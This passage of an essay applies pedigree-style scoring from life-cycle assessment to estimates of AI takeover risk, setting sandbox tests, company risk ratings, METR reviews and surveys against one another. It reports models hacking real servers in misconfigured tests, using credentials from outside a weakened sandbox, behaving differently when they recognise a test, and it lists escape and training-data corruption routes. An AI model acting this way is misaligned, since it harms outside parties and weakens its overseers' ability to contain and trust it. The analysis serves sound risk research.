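| Hacking tests where a model might have been online (first scan) | 3 in about 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| All kinds of tests and training (wider scan) | 4 in about 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

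Most of the difference probably comes from the denominators. Models had both a reason to hack something and a way to do it in few of the 481 million transcripts. Both rows are real measurements, so a critic could accurately quote the top one and a company the bottom one.

A third kind of test tempts the model to break rules. In November 2026 Anthropic placed several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from other systems. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

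The incidents clearly change Hadshar's account in one respect, because misbehaviour by highly capable models has now affected real outsiders. It is less clear whether any of it counts as power-seeking. Hadshar uses Carlsmith's definition, which requires an effort to gain *and maintain* power because of a problem with the system's objectives. A model that breaks into a server to finish a hacking exercise gains access, but if it stops using that access once it has the data, it isn't trying to maintain power.

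The counts also don't show why the models did it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later retreated from the letter. Misconfiguration can't explain AISI's result, because AISI had deliberately enabled internet access.

### Can training fix it?

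The fall from 39% to 3.1% may be excellent news, depending on how well the improvement carries over to situations unlike the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) studied that question with older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases resembling a test of fictional dilemmas improved its score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked much better. It cut the model's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite a different task from acting well.

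A low rate of misbehaviour on a test doesn't show whether a model has learned a general lesson or only how to pass that test. Kutasov and colleagues' result is encouraging because it suggests that models can learn general lessons, but the researchers also had to measure success with tests and audits.

### Why 3.1% is not a takeover probability

The probability of a takeover can't be calculated by compounding a misbehaviour rate over many scenarios. If a model oversteps its limits in 3.1% of scenarios, the chance that it does so at least once in 100 independent scenarios is 1 − 0.969^100, or about 96%. With 1,000 scenarios it is practically certain. These are probabilities of at least one unauthorised use of a file or password, and such incidents would not amount to a takeover however many there were.

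The multiplication rule shows what is missing. For a route to takeover that starts with this sort of misbehaviour:

P(takeover by this route) = P(serious misbehaviour outside tests) × P(capability, given that) × P(opportunity, given those) × P(persistence, given all three)

Even if 3.1% were correct for the first factor, the product would depend almost entirely on the other three. It is about 0.4% if each of them is 50%, and about three in 100 million if each is 1%. There is no accepted way to choose between these values, and Carlsmith's premises about failures and disempowerment are guesses about much the same things.

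Researchers have studied *capability* more than any other factor. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. However, the tasks weren't hard enough to put an upper limit on what the model could do. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

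*Opportunity* depends on how people deploy a model as well as on the model itself. The weakened sandbox measures what a model does when it finds an opening, and the misconfigured tests give some idea of how often openings occur. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, counts 141,006 occasions on which a model had unintended internet access, and Anthropic didn't notice until trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

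*Persistence* matters because a takeover would probably need many steps over a long time, while people tried to stop it. Most observed misbehaviour ends with the task. Anthropic found one kind of misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs of a later model, Mythos 5.1, and all of it was aimed at finishing the user's task. Anthropic found no long-running strategic deception, which is evidence against persistence in that model, provided that the monitoring would have caught it.

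The remaining gap is between how AI models behave in tests and how they behave elsewhere. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and a model that behaves well for that reason may behave worse outside the test. Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In the four misconfigured tests, the models had been led to expect a simulation, and a model that attacks a company it believes is imaginary might leave a real one alone. Because neither the size nor the direction of the error is known, the best response is to lower the Fit score.

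If a model misbehaves in none of 10,000 independent runs, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of misbehavior under those conditions is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model that handles a million tasks a day could still misbehave 300 times a day. And if takeover requires only one successful attempt in circumstances that no test reproduced, the 10,000 runs provide very little evidence about its probability.

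### What a company means by "low"

AI companies sometimes publish an overall judgement of risk, but in words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) rated the model's alignment risk "very low", though higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its general rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, which covers its most capable models, from "very low" to "low".

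These are probability claims, even without a percentage. "Low" is informative only if it excludes some numbers, and a reader can fairly ask which ones. A 1% chance per year would be low for a flooded basement but not for the loss of a country.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the 186-page document behind the August rating, at least sets out an argument. It defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that safeguards fail to prevent. The total has three parts. Misalignment may be known or unknown, and if it is unknown it may be *pervasive*, appearing across a broad range of situations, or *context-dependent*, appearing only in circumstances narrow enough for testers to miss. For each part:

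expected harm = P(it exists) × harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic then uses words rather than numbers for the values in its formula. It rates the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and, with less confidence, gives the same rating to context-dependent misalignment. It considers unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". It judges that safeguards are "likely" to limit catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to limit it from pervasive misalignment. Much of this depends on the claim that the models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to plan something without revealing it in their written reasoning.

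Mowshowitz broadly accepts the rating but not all of the argument. He calls the formula an accounting identity, true by definition but of doubtful use when nobody can measure its terms. He disagrees that safeguards are even somewhat likely to contain pervasive misalignment, because it could exist only if Anthropic had already failed to detect it. He also doubts the list of eight routes to catastrophe, which includes a model escaping from the company's computers and a model corrupting its successors' training data. Explaining why each listed danger has been dealt with shows little about dangers missing from the list. He argues that the analysis concentrates on deliberate harm and overlooks damage that an AI system does incidentally while pursuing something else.

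According to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic's claims pointed to a "very low" risk, but in August the company raised its estimate to "low" as a precaution because it had become less certain. This caution was responsible, but it put doubts about the evidence into the estimate itself, whereas NUSAP records them separately. Someone who sees only the change from "very low" to "low" can't tell whether the models became more dangerous or Anthropic became less sure of its methods.

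### Agreeing with the answer but not the argument

METR reviewed the misalignment part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

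A "low" risk rating is much less reassuring if it depends on the model being unable to do enough damage, because that reassurance lasts only until a more capable model arrives. If a model is safe because its training gave it good goals, a more capable version may be safe too. METR couldn't find the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities with its hardest software tasks.

In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) examined a different section of Anthropic's February report, about AI automating research, and agreed that the risk was "very low". It added that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Other evidence, including METR's own tests, persuaded METR. A conclusion can be true even if the evidence offered for it is weak, so METR's agreement does not mean that the report's evidence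 was strong.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact anything. The company redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But examples that appeared only in the internal version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

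Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Protecting information from competitors is a good reason for secrecy, and the table is a good way to handle it, but readers still have to take METR's word for what the hidden evidence showed.

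### Scoring a count, a rating and a review

Here are the scores of the sandbox result and the two "low" judgements, as evidence about takeover by misaligned AI.

| Criterion | Sandbox test, 3.1% | Anthropic, "low" | METR, "low" | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 3 | 2 | 2 | The test's full records aren't public; both judgements leave "low" without a number and rely partly on withheld evidence |
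| Method | 2–3 | 1–2 | 1 | Scenario tests are common in a young field; Anthropic's argument is structured but disputed; METR gives a best guess after a light review |
| Empirical basis | 3–4 | 2 | 2 | The test measures behaviour directly; the judgements infer a catastrophe's likelihood from such measurements |
| Peer acceptance | 2 | 2 | 1 | Experts dispute what test results imply; METR accepts Anthropic's conclusion but not its case; METR's review has had little scrutiny |
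| Fit to the event | 1 | 2 | 2 | Misusing a password is only weakly related to takeover; the judgements cover catastrophic harm, but only from models that existed in July 2026 |
| Validation | 1 | 1 | 0–1 | Other tests and monitoring check the rate indirectly; METR checked the rating using Anthropic's own account |
| Total out of 24 | 12–14 | 10–11 | 8–9 | |
| Grade | 0.5–0.6 | 0.4–0.5 | 0.3–0.4 | |

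Both judgements would gain a point for Source if Anthropic published the withheld examples, whether that evidence was reassuring or worrying. METR has revealed that some of it is worrying, so the public version deserves slightly less trust than its length suggests.

METR's judgement gets a lower grade than the company's own rating because METR, as it acknowledges, spent less effort and gave a shorter argument. This looks unfair to METR as the outside reviewer. Someone choosing whom to believe might still prefer METR, since it isn't assessing its own products.

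The sandbox test has the best grade of the three and may beat the forecasting tournament's 0.5, but its 3.1% isn't an estimate of takeover. If an analyst combined that figure with guesses for capability, opportunity and persistence to estimate takeover, the resulting estimate would not keep the good grade under the weak-link rule.

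## How far the scores themselves can be trusted

Another assessor could reverse the Method scores for METR's and Anthropic's "low" ratings without making an obvious mistake. Nobody appears to have asked two people to score AI risk estimates independently. The best evidence on whether assessors would agree comes from life-cycle assessment, where practitioners have used pedigree matrices for thirty years.

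The seven people who tested the life-cycle matrix in 1998 scored the same ten data sets, each for a different industrial process. They agreed on most scores, and when they differed it was usually by one level. Fewer than 10% of the scores differed in a way that affected the overall assessment of a data set. These results are encouraging, although one of the matrix's designers ran the test. Raters will also find it harder to agree on AI estimates. The life-cycle scores depend mostly on the age of the data and the places and technologies they cover, which raters can often look up, whereas deciding whether a method is "preliminary" or merely "disputed" takes judgment.

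Later users have been less satisfied. *A data quality assessment method for life cycle inventories in LCA*, a student project by Bagchus (2023), reports interviews with 19 life-cycle experts. One problem they raised was that the matrix needs so much interpretation that its results aren't reproducible. Bagchus proposes replacing some judgements with fixed rules, such as comparing the carbon intensity of two countries' electricity to decide how well data from one represent the other. Two people who follow that rule must get the same score, but the score could be wrong, since countries with equally clean electricity can have very different farms and mines. Scorers would likewise agree if an AI sheet scored Source by counting pages, but the score would be worthless.

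Raw agreement can also mislead. The Unjournal's *Aggregation of evaluators judgments (modeling)* explains a better measure called Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree completely, 0 when they might as well be guessing, and negative when one tends to rate high what the other rates low. It compares the disagreement observed with the disagreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

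Suppose two raters each give 90% of AI estimates a 0 for Validation and the other 10% a 1. By chance alone, they would differ on about 18% of the estimates. If they differ on 15%, they agree on 85%, but alpha is only about 0.17 because 15% is only slightly below the rate expected by chance. Nearly every AI estimate scores 0 or 1 for Validation, so a high percentage of agreement on those scores would show little about the raters' skill.

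### Why competent raters differ

Raters may read the same cell differently. Ciroth, Muller and colleagues (2013), in *Empirically based uncertainty factors for the pedigree matrix in ecoinvent*, found that a few descriptions in the life-cycle matrix were open to interpretation. On the AI sheet, one rater may call an estimate an "educated guess" where another calls it "crude speculation", and clearer wording would help. Raters may also know different things. Someone who has read METR's criticisms of Anthropic's report will probably score it lower than someone who hasn't, and the two can settle that difference by sharing what they have read.

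Neither remedy works when raters belong to rival schools of thought. If a model takes a password from outside its sandbox during a test, one rater may see an early, small case of the behaviour that could lead to takeover, and give the test 3 for Fit. Another may see a program that is too eager to finish its task, and give the test 1. The average is 2, a score that neither rater thinks is right. Publishing both scores with the raters' reasons is more informative, because the gap shows how divided the field is.

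Kite diagrams, like those drawn for the TIMER energy model, have a spoke for each criterion and mark such gaps with an amber area between the lowest and highest scores. One harsh rater can shrink the green area inside it, so the diagram needs a note on whether one rater or half of them gave the low score. Boone, Van der Stede and colleagues (2009), in *NUSAP Method for Evaluating the Data Quality*, drew kite diagrams for a model of salmonella in minced pork, and the experts' scores helped them choose 20 of the 101 inputs initially listed.

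### One survey, two raters

The survey of 2,778 AI researchers shows how wide the amber area can be. Its median of 5% got 9–11 points out of 24. A sceptic and a sympathiser could each defend quite different scores:

| Criterion | Sceptic | Sympathiser | What they disagree about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 2 | 3 | Whether open questions and data make up for respondents who gave no reasons |
| Method | 1 | 3 | Whether answers that change with the wording are still the best a young field has |
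| Empirical basis | 0 | 1 | Whether people who had barely considered the question were making educated guesses |
| Peer acceptance | 1 | 2 | How much publication in a journal counts when critics reject the result |
| Fit to the event | 1 | 3 | Whether "extinction or disempowerment" is close to takeover or a mixture of disasters |
| Validation | 0 | 1 | Whether forecasts of AI milestones say anything about forecasts of catastrophe |
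| Total out of 24 | 5 | 13 | |
| Grade | 0.2 | 0.5 | |

The survey's rank among its rivals depends on the rater, because Christiano's 22%, with 9–10 points, and the forecasting tournament, with 11–12, both fall between the two raters' totals for it. But even the sympathiser's 13 is far below the 21–22 for an asteroid impact, and neither rater gives the survey more than 1 for Empirical basis or Validation, so both would have to agree that its 5% is not a measurement of the danger.

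The sceptic also has to score other estimates as strictly as the survey. LeCun's "below 0.01%" started with 5 points, but it drops to 3 if the sceptic treats its evidence as speculation and its loosely defined event as a poor fit. Anyone who uses harsh scores to dismiss the survey therefore can't claim that LeCun's figure is better supported.

### What practitioners think of the matrix

Qin, Cucurachi and Suh (2020), in *Perceived uncertainties of characterization in LCA*, asked people who had published on uncertainty in life-cycle assessment what they thought of the pedigree approach. They invited 197 people, and 47 answered. Of those, 49% approved of using the approach to estimate uncertainty and 26% disapproved.

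Among people who had worked in the field for at least six years and knew the pedigree approach, 38% disapproved of it, compared with 5% of the others. (The paper's abstract and discussion disagree on whether 15% of this group strongly approved and 19% strongly disapproved, or the reverse, but the difference is only about one person.) Critics mostly complained that the approach lacks empirical support, while supporters valued it for filling gaps when nobody has measured the uncertainty.

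The survey also tested whether these experts could judge a known spread by showing them the figure for American men's heights and asking how much the men's weights vary. The correct answer implies a 95% range that reaches about 14% above the median, but their average answer implied one that reaches about 41% above it. Qin and colleagues used such errors to correct the experts' other answers. This correction is sensible, but it assumes that people misjudge industrial data in the same way as body weights.

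### Checking the scores against data

The life-cycle database ecoinvent originally used expert judgement to set how much uncertainty each score added. Ciroth, Muller and colleagues tried to replace those figures with measured ones. They used data from outside ecoinvent to avoid circular reasoning, and loosened one criterion at a time. For age, for example, they compared the spread of vehicle emissions data from 2010 with the spread over successively longer periods, such as 2005–2010 and 2000–2010. The ratio between the spreads shows how much uncertainty the older data add.

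| Criterion, at a score of 4 (poor) | Factor based on judgement | Factor based on data |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 1.20 | 1.69 |
| Completeness | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| Time | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Technology | 1.49 | 2.08 |

In slides from 2013, Ciroth calls the new factors "different, but not very different". That description is fair for completeness and time, where the experts had guessed very well, but not for reliability or technology. Replacing the old factors with the new ones in ecoinvent's formula widens the range for the bakery oven's energy use from 6.2–16.2 kilowatt-hours to about 4–25. Qin and colleagues read the same research as evidence that ecoinvent tends to underestimate uncertainty, and they cite a study of major American crops that found a large underestimate for farm inputs.

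The same score can also stand for very different amounts of error. A geography score of 3 means the data come from an area with similar production conditions. Using such data multiplied the spread by 1.08 in a European pollution register but by 1.48 in North American transport statistics. Ciroth also says lead and sulphur dioxide in European transport data are a problem for general factors. Regulators removed most of the lead and sulphur from fuel, which probably made old figures for both pollutants unusually misleading.

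*All LCA models are wrong. Are some of them useful?* (2026) describes the pedigree approach as a model with its own assumptions and errors, and notes that ecoinvent agrees more comparisons with measured uncertainty are needed. New technologies are the hardest case because uncertainty is highest when the tools for assessing it are least reliable, as *Controversy and consensus* (2025) observes. The AI sheet avoids one danger by not turning scores into error ranges. But researchers can't repeat Ciroth's check on takeover estimates. They could test whether forecasts with better profiles are more accurate only by using questions that resolve sooner.

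### Adding up ranks

The numbers on the sheet are ranks. A 4 for Empirical basis is better than a 2, but not necessarily twice as good. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, argues that only the order has meaning on such scales, so sums and products are undefined. One of his examples is a military standard that would rate a fuel leak of one ounce, five times an hour, as a medium risk because each leak is negligible. It would rate a leak of ten pounds once a week as a high risk, although the smaller, more frequent leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

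Two invented AI estimates show what this means for grades:

| Criterion | A: a count of misbehaviour in tests | B: a reasoned forecast of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 3 | 3 |
| Method | 3 | 2 |
| Empirical basis | 3 | 1 |
| Peer acceptance | 2 | 2 |
| Fit to the event | 0 | 4 |
| Validation | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

A and B both get a grade of 0.5, although A has good evidence about the wrong event and B has hardly any evidence about the right one. The tie also depends on how the levels are numbered. If the five levels were worth 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 points, B would score 17 and A 15. If they were worth 0, 1, 2, 5 and 6, A would score 18 and B 16. Both schemes keep the levels in the same order, and nothing in the descriptions favours either scheme. Kite diagrams don't solve this, because a kite's area depends on the order of its spokes. With the criteria in the order above, A's kite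 is 50% larger than B's.

*A framework for increasing the availability of life cycle inventory data* deals with part of the problem by counting the weakest score four extra times. On the AI sheet, that would be:

(sum of the six scores + 4 × lowest score) / 10

An estimate with 2 for everything would get 2.0 out of 4, while A and B, which also total 12, would both get 1.2. The formula reveals a zero that the total hides, but it doesn't distinguish A from B.

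An estimate that scores at least as high as another on every criterion, and higher on at least one, ranks above it however anyone numbers or weights the levels. The tournament's medians and Christiano's 22% both rank above Amodei's range by this test, and the asteroid estimate ranks above all three. The test can't rank the tournament against Christiano, because the tournament has a better method but Christiano's estimate is for the right event. A grade is useful for a rough first look, but differences of 0.1 mean very little. *Integrated environmental and nutritional efficiencies of local foods in Indonesia* takes a similar approach, averaging its pedigree scores but presenting the result as a qualitative appraisal.

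### Does the acceptance score reward conformity?

Experts can reject a good idea for a long time. Most geologists dismissed Alfred Wegener's case for drifting continents in the 1920s, so it would have lost points for Peer acceptance regardless of its evidence. New fields also lose points, since the sheet gives them a 1 for being "embryonic". The practitioners surveyed by Qin and colleagues also seem to have doubted the value of consensus as a criterion. They rated six possible criteria for judging the models that convert emissions into environmental effects, and "level of consensus" came last, with 3.09 out of 5. Experienced respondents gave it 2.89, slightly below neutral.

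The criterion makes little difference to the totals for AI estimates. Removing it and dividing by 20 instead of 24 changes none of their grades by more than 0.1. It still belongs in the profile because it records whether other specialists have examined an estimate. A low score is a reason to look at their objections, but it doesn't show that the objections are right.

### Counting one weakness twice

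Criteria can overlap. In Ciroth's example, cars from 1990 and 2010 differ in technology partly because they differ in age, so an old figure may lose points for both age and technology. Krisper adds that strongly correlated factors together provide no more information than one of them alone.

Method and Validation overlap on the AI sheet, since both depend partly on how a method has performed on similar questions. The effect of this double counting is small. Averaging the two into a single criterion would raise Christiano's grade by about 0.05 and leave the tournament's at about 0.5. But merging them would hide the difference between a respectable method and one that has been checked. The experts in the pork study apparently recognized that difference, since Boone and colleagues report that validation scored significantly lower than the other criteria, including method.

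### Low scores as a weapon

A company that opposes regulation could quote the 0.4 score for Carlsmith's takeover estimate and leave out the 0.2 for LeCun's, and campaigners could do the reverse. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, says that treating low pedigree scores as a sign of bad science is a typical pitfall of NUSAP, and calls it "physics-envy" when people do this to whole disciplines. In its view, pedigree scores reflect the limits of knowledge in a field, and judging the quality of a particular study requires examining that study more closely.

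The AI sheet mixes authors' shortcomings with the field's limits. The Source score is mostly the author's responsibility, while a 0 for Validation usually means that nobody in the field can yet do what a higher score requires. Christiano could gain two points for Source by explaining his numbers, but working harder wouldn't earn him the four points for Validation. An opponent could hide this difference by quoting only the total, which is a good reason to publish the profile and the explanation for each score first.

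PBL also warns of the opposite bias, in which raters give high scores to numbers that they or their institutes helped to produce. It recommends an open process run by trained facilitators. For AI risk, that would mean that the same panel scores the estimates on both sides, and that neither a company nor its critics score the company's estimates alone. People could still quote selectively afterwards, but a published table covering both sides makes this easy to spot.

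### Likelihood and confidence in other fields

Other fields also separate how likely something is from how well anyone knows it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change rates evidence as limited, medium or robust and agreement as low, medium or high, then combines the two into a level of confidence. It has a separate scale for likelihood, on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. For AI risk, rating evidence and agreement separately would distinguish the surveyed researchers' answers from those of the 241 language models. Both sets of answers rest on limited evidence, but the researchers' vary widely while the models' are close together.

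GRADE, a system behind many medical guidelines, rates the certainty of a whole body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and raters lower it for faults such as indirectness, meaning that the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from the ones that matter. Severe indirectness could bring even a well-run experiment down from high to low. This approach would correct a flaw in the AI sheet, where Anthropic's sandbox test scored only 1 for Fit but still got a grade of 0.5–0.6 because five other criteria made up for it.

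American intelligence analysts report their confidence in a judgement separately from its likelihood, and their standards forbid putting both in the same sentence because readers easily confuse "low confidence" with "unlikely". Their confidence can rest on secret sources, just as an AI company's can rest on unpublished test results. A company that reported its confidence separately could say how much its unpublished evidence supports a rating, but outsiders couldn't check the claim, so graders using the sheet would still treat that evidence as absent.

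In *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, the risk researcher Terje Aven writes a probability as P(A | K), the probability of event A given background knowledge K, and argues that people should also state how strong K is. He would call food safe only if the probability of harm is small enough and the knowledge behind it is strong enough. In *Comparing and integrating the NUSAP notational scheme*, Berner and Flage (2016) found strong parallels between NUSAP and risk assessments of this sort, and recommended that these assessments use NUSAP's diagrams.

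Aven's notation would make AI forecasters write down what they are assuming. Suppose someone puts the chance of takeover at one in ten million, provided that AI systems never develop goals of their own. If there is a 1% chance that this assumption is wrong, and a 5% chance of takeover if it is, that route alone contributes:

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

The risk is then about 5,000 times the stated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that K is false.

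## What a weak grade implies for belief and policy

Forecasters who doubt their assumptions can include that doubt in the number, as the one-in-2,000 calculation does. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not rely on such numbers at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they review the ways people try to justify a probability of extinction from AI and argue that nobody can justify one to a sceptic.

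One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events, which form a *reference class*. Car insurers have a good one, and using different past data might change an insurer's estimate by about 20%. Political events are harder to classify. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock gives the example of Greece leaving the euro, which a forecaster could compare with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency conversions. For extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI, or whether people would lose control of it.

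Another way to get a probability is to calculate it from a trusted theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts. The closest attempts for AI assume that a machine as capable as a person needs about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that is true, it doesn't show who would be in control.

The remaining basis for these probabilities is personal judgement. Forecasters who can't explain their judgement can point to a good track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting extinction, and that scoring rules hardly penalise people who exaggerate rare dangers.

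They accept such forecasts as an academic exercise or for private decisions. But they think a government, which has to explain to people why it is limiting their freedom, shouldn't base those limits on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly. A firm that depends on open models could fairly object if the only reason for the ban were a probability that nobody can explain.

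Most of the argument corresponds to criteria on the scoring sheet:

| Step in the argument | Criterion | Scores for individuals, surveys and forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| No similar past events | Empirical basis | 0–1 |
| No adequate theory | Method | 0–3 |
| No relevant record of accuracy | Validation | 0–1 |
| Judgement without explanation | Source | 1–3 |
| Reasonable people can reject it | Peer acceptance | 0–2 |

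The scores support the argument well on evidence and validation but less well on method and source, where estimates differ a lot. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between estimates, praising the 2022 tournament for its transparency but wanting policymakers to ignore surveys that simply combine researchers' answers.

The argument doesn't cover Fit to the event, although a commenter on the essay raised a serious problem with it. Policymakers need to know how much a law would change the risk, and a probability of doom doesn't measure that. Astronomers can estimate the danger from an asteroid as if nobody will try to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because developers already try to make their systems controllable to sell them.

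Narayanan and Kapoor restated their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032 until further measurements settled the question. This position is more hopeful than theirs in 2024, when they had seen little evidence that could change anyone's mind. The comparison is imperfect because the risk from AI depends partly on what companies and governments decide to do, whereas YR4's path was already fixed.

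Other critics made this argument in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects that most people will assume the figure is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events.

### Does uncertainty favour low estimates?

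People can make useful forecasts of events that have never happened before. On Metaculus, the combined forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion, while the press was running confident articles on both sides. But forecasters had earlier wars to compare with and fresh news every day, so the invasion was much easier to forecast than AI takeover is. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that a unique event can in principle be given a probability, but they object to the quality of the probabilities published for AI risk.

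Avoiding numbers doesn't solve the problem either. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", but "negligible" is as vague as Anthropic's "low".

If nobody can estimate the risk, we can't conclude that it is small. Scott Alexander's blog post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* criticises the argument that everything will be fine because AI's effects are unpredictable. If a 100-mile-long alien starship were approaching Earth, we would have no past cases to go by, but we wouldn't conclude that it was harmless. The post also shows how easily people can choose a reference class to suit their conclusion. Of about a hundred major inventions, none has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. Counting instead the dozen or so times that a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor suggests a risk near 100%.

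Alexander goes too far when he says that total uncertainty about a statement calls for a probability of 50%. Someone who knew nothing about the future of AI would then have to give 50% each to a takeover, a permanent worldwide ban and a technical plateau that keeps AI weak. At most one of these can be the outcome, so their probabilities can't add up to 150%. His own estimate of 33% needs specific reasons, as does an estimate of 0.01%.

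Narayanan and Kapoor explain in a footnote that they look for bias in only one direction because high estimates are the ones people use to argue for restrictions, and so the ones that need defending. But in the same essay they say that restricting AI development is "likely to increase x-risk". That claim compares the probability of catastrophe with and without restrictions, so it needs a pedigree as much as Carlsmith's 5% does. In their 2025 essay, they say more cautiously that limiting who can obtain powerful AI might make catastrophic risks worse, and that the effects of such policies are uncertain in both direction and size.

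### Adding doubt to the number

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for what to believe about an estimate when the argument behind it may be wrong. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A published estimate is usually just P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument behind the estimate holds. Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure.

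In 1999, a group of physicists estimated the risk that a new American particle collider would create "strange matter" that consumed the planet. Their argument, which had about 30 steps, put the risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the estimated risk. The collider had been running for five years before other researchers noticed a flaw. The argument relied on Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but nobody would have been alive to observe Earth's destruction. Correcting the flaw lowered the upper limit on the risk, so a faulty argument doesn't necessarily mean the danger is greater than estimated.

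An extremely low probability estimate needs an almost infallible argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody can be that sure their argument contains no mistake.

According to Ord and colleagues, the correction hardly matters for moderate estimates, and might change 10% to 10.001%. But they had in mind arguments about as reliable as published scientific papers. When an estimate has a weak pedigree, the chance that its reasoning is wrong may be 20% or 40% rather than 0.1%, and even a moderate estimate can change substantially. The two cases below use the medians of the 2022 superforecasters and the 2026 summit attendees, and treat them as if they were about the same event. The other inputs are invented.

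| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.38% | 25% |
| Chance that the reasoning is sound | 80% | 60% |
| Probability if it isn't (the fallback) | 5% | 3% |
| Contribution if sound | 0.3% | 15% |
| Contribution if unsound | 1% | 1.2% |
| Revised probability | 1.3% | 16.2% |

The low estimate more than triples and the high one falls by about a third, so the high estimate is now about 12 times the low one, down from 66 times. Doubt moves each estimate towards its fallback, whether that is higher or lower. If the fallback for the high estimate were 40% instead of 3%, the revised probability would be 31%, higher than the original 25%.

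Showing that the 25% estimate is badly supported doesn't show that the risk is nearly zero. Even if the risk were zero whenever the reasoning failed, a reader would need to give the reasoning less than a 4% chance of being sound to bring the estimate below 1%.

The most extreme estimates are the most sensitive to doubt about the reasoning behind them. Suppose LeCun would fall back to an estimate of just 1% if his reasoning for "below 0.01%" turned out to be unsound. He would have to be more than 99% sure of that reasoning to keep his overall estimate below 0.01%. Similarly, if Yampolskiy's fallback from 99.9% were 50%, he would have to be about 98% sure of his reasoning to stay above 99%.

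### Where does the fallback come from?

About three-quarters of the revised 1.3% comes from the fallback. A fallback of 0.5% would give 0.4%, and a fallback of 20% would give 4.3%. Ord and colleagues consider the fallback the hardest part of the formula to estimate, and admit that we have very little idea what it should be for the Large Hadron Collider.

The fallback should also reflect what someone learns from the argument's failure, as well as what they believed before reading it. Learning that the best reasons for expecting safety are wrong should raise the probability of disaster, and learning that the best reasons for expecting disaster are wrong should lower it. This could justify a higher fallback for the low estimate than for the high one, but it doesn't justify exactly 5% and 3%.

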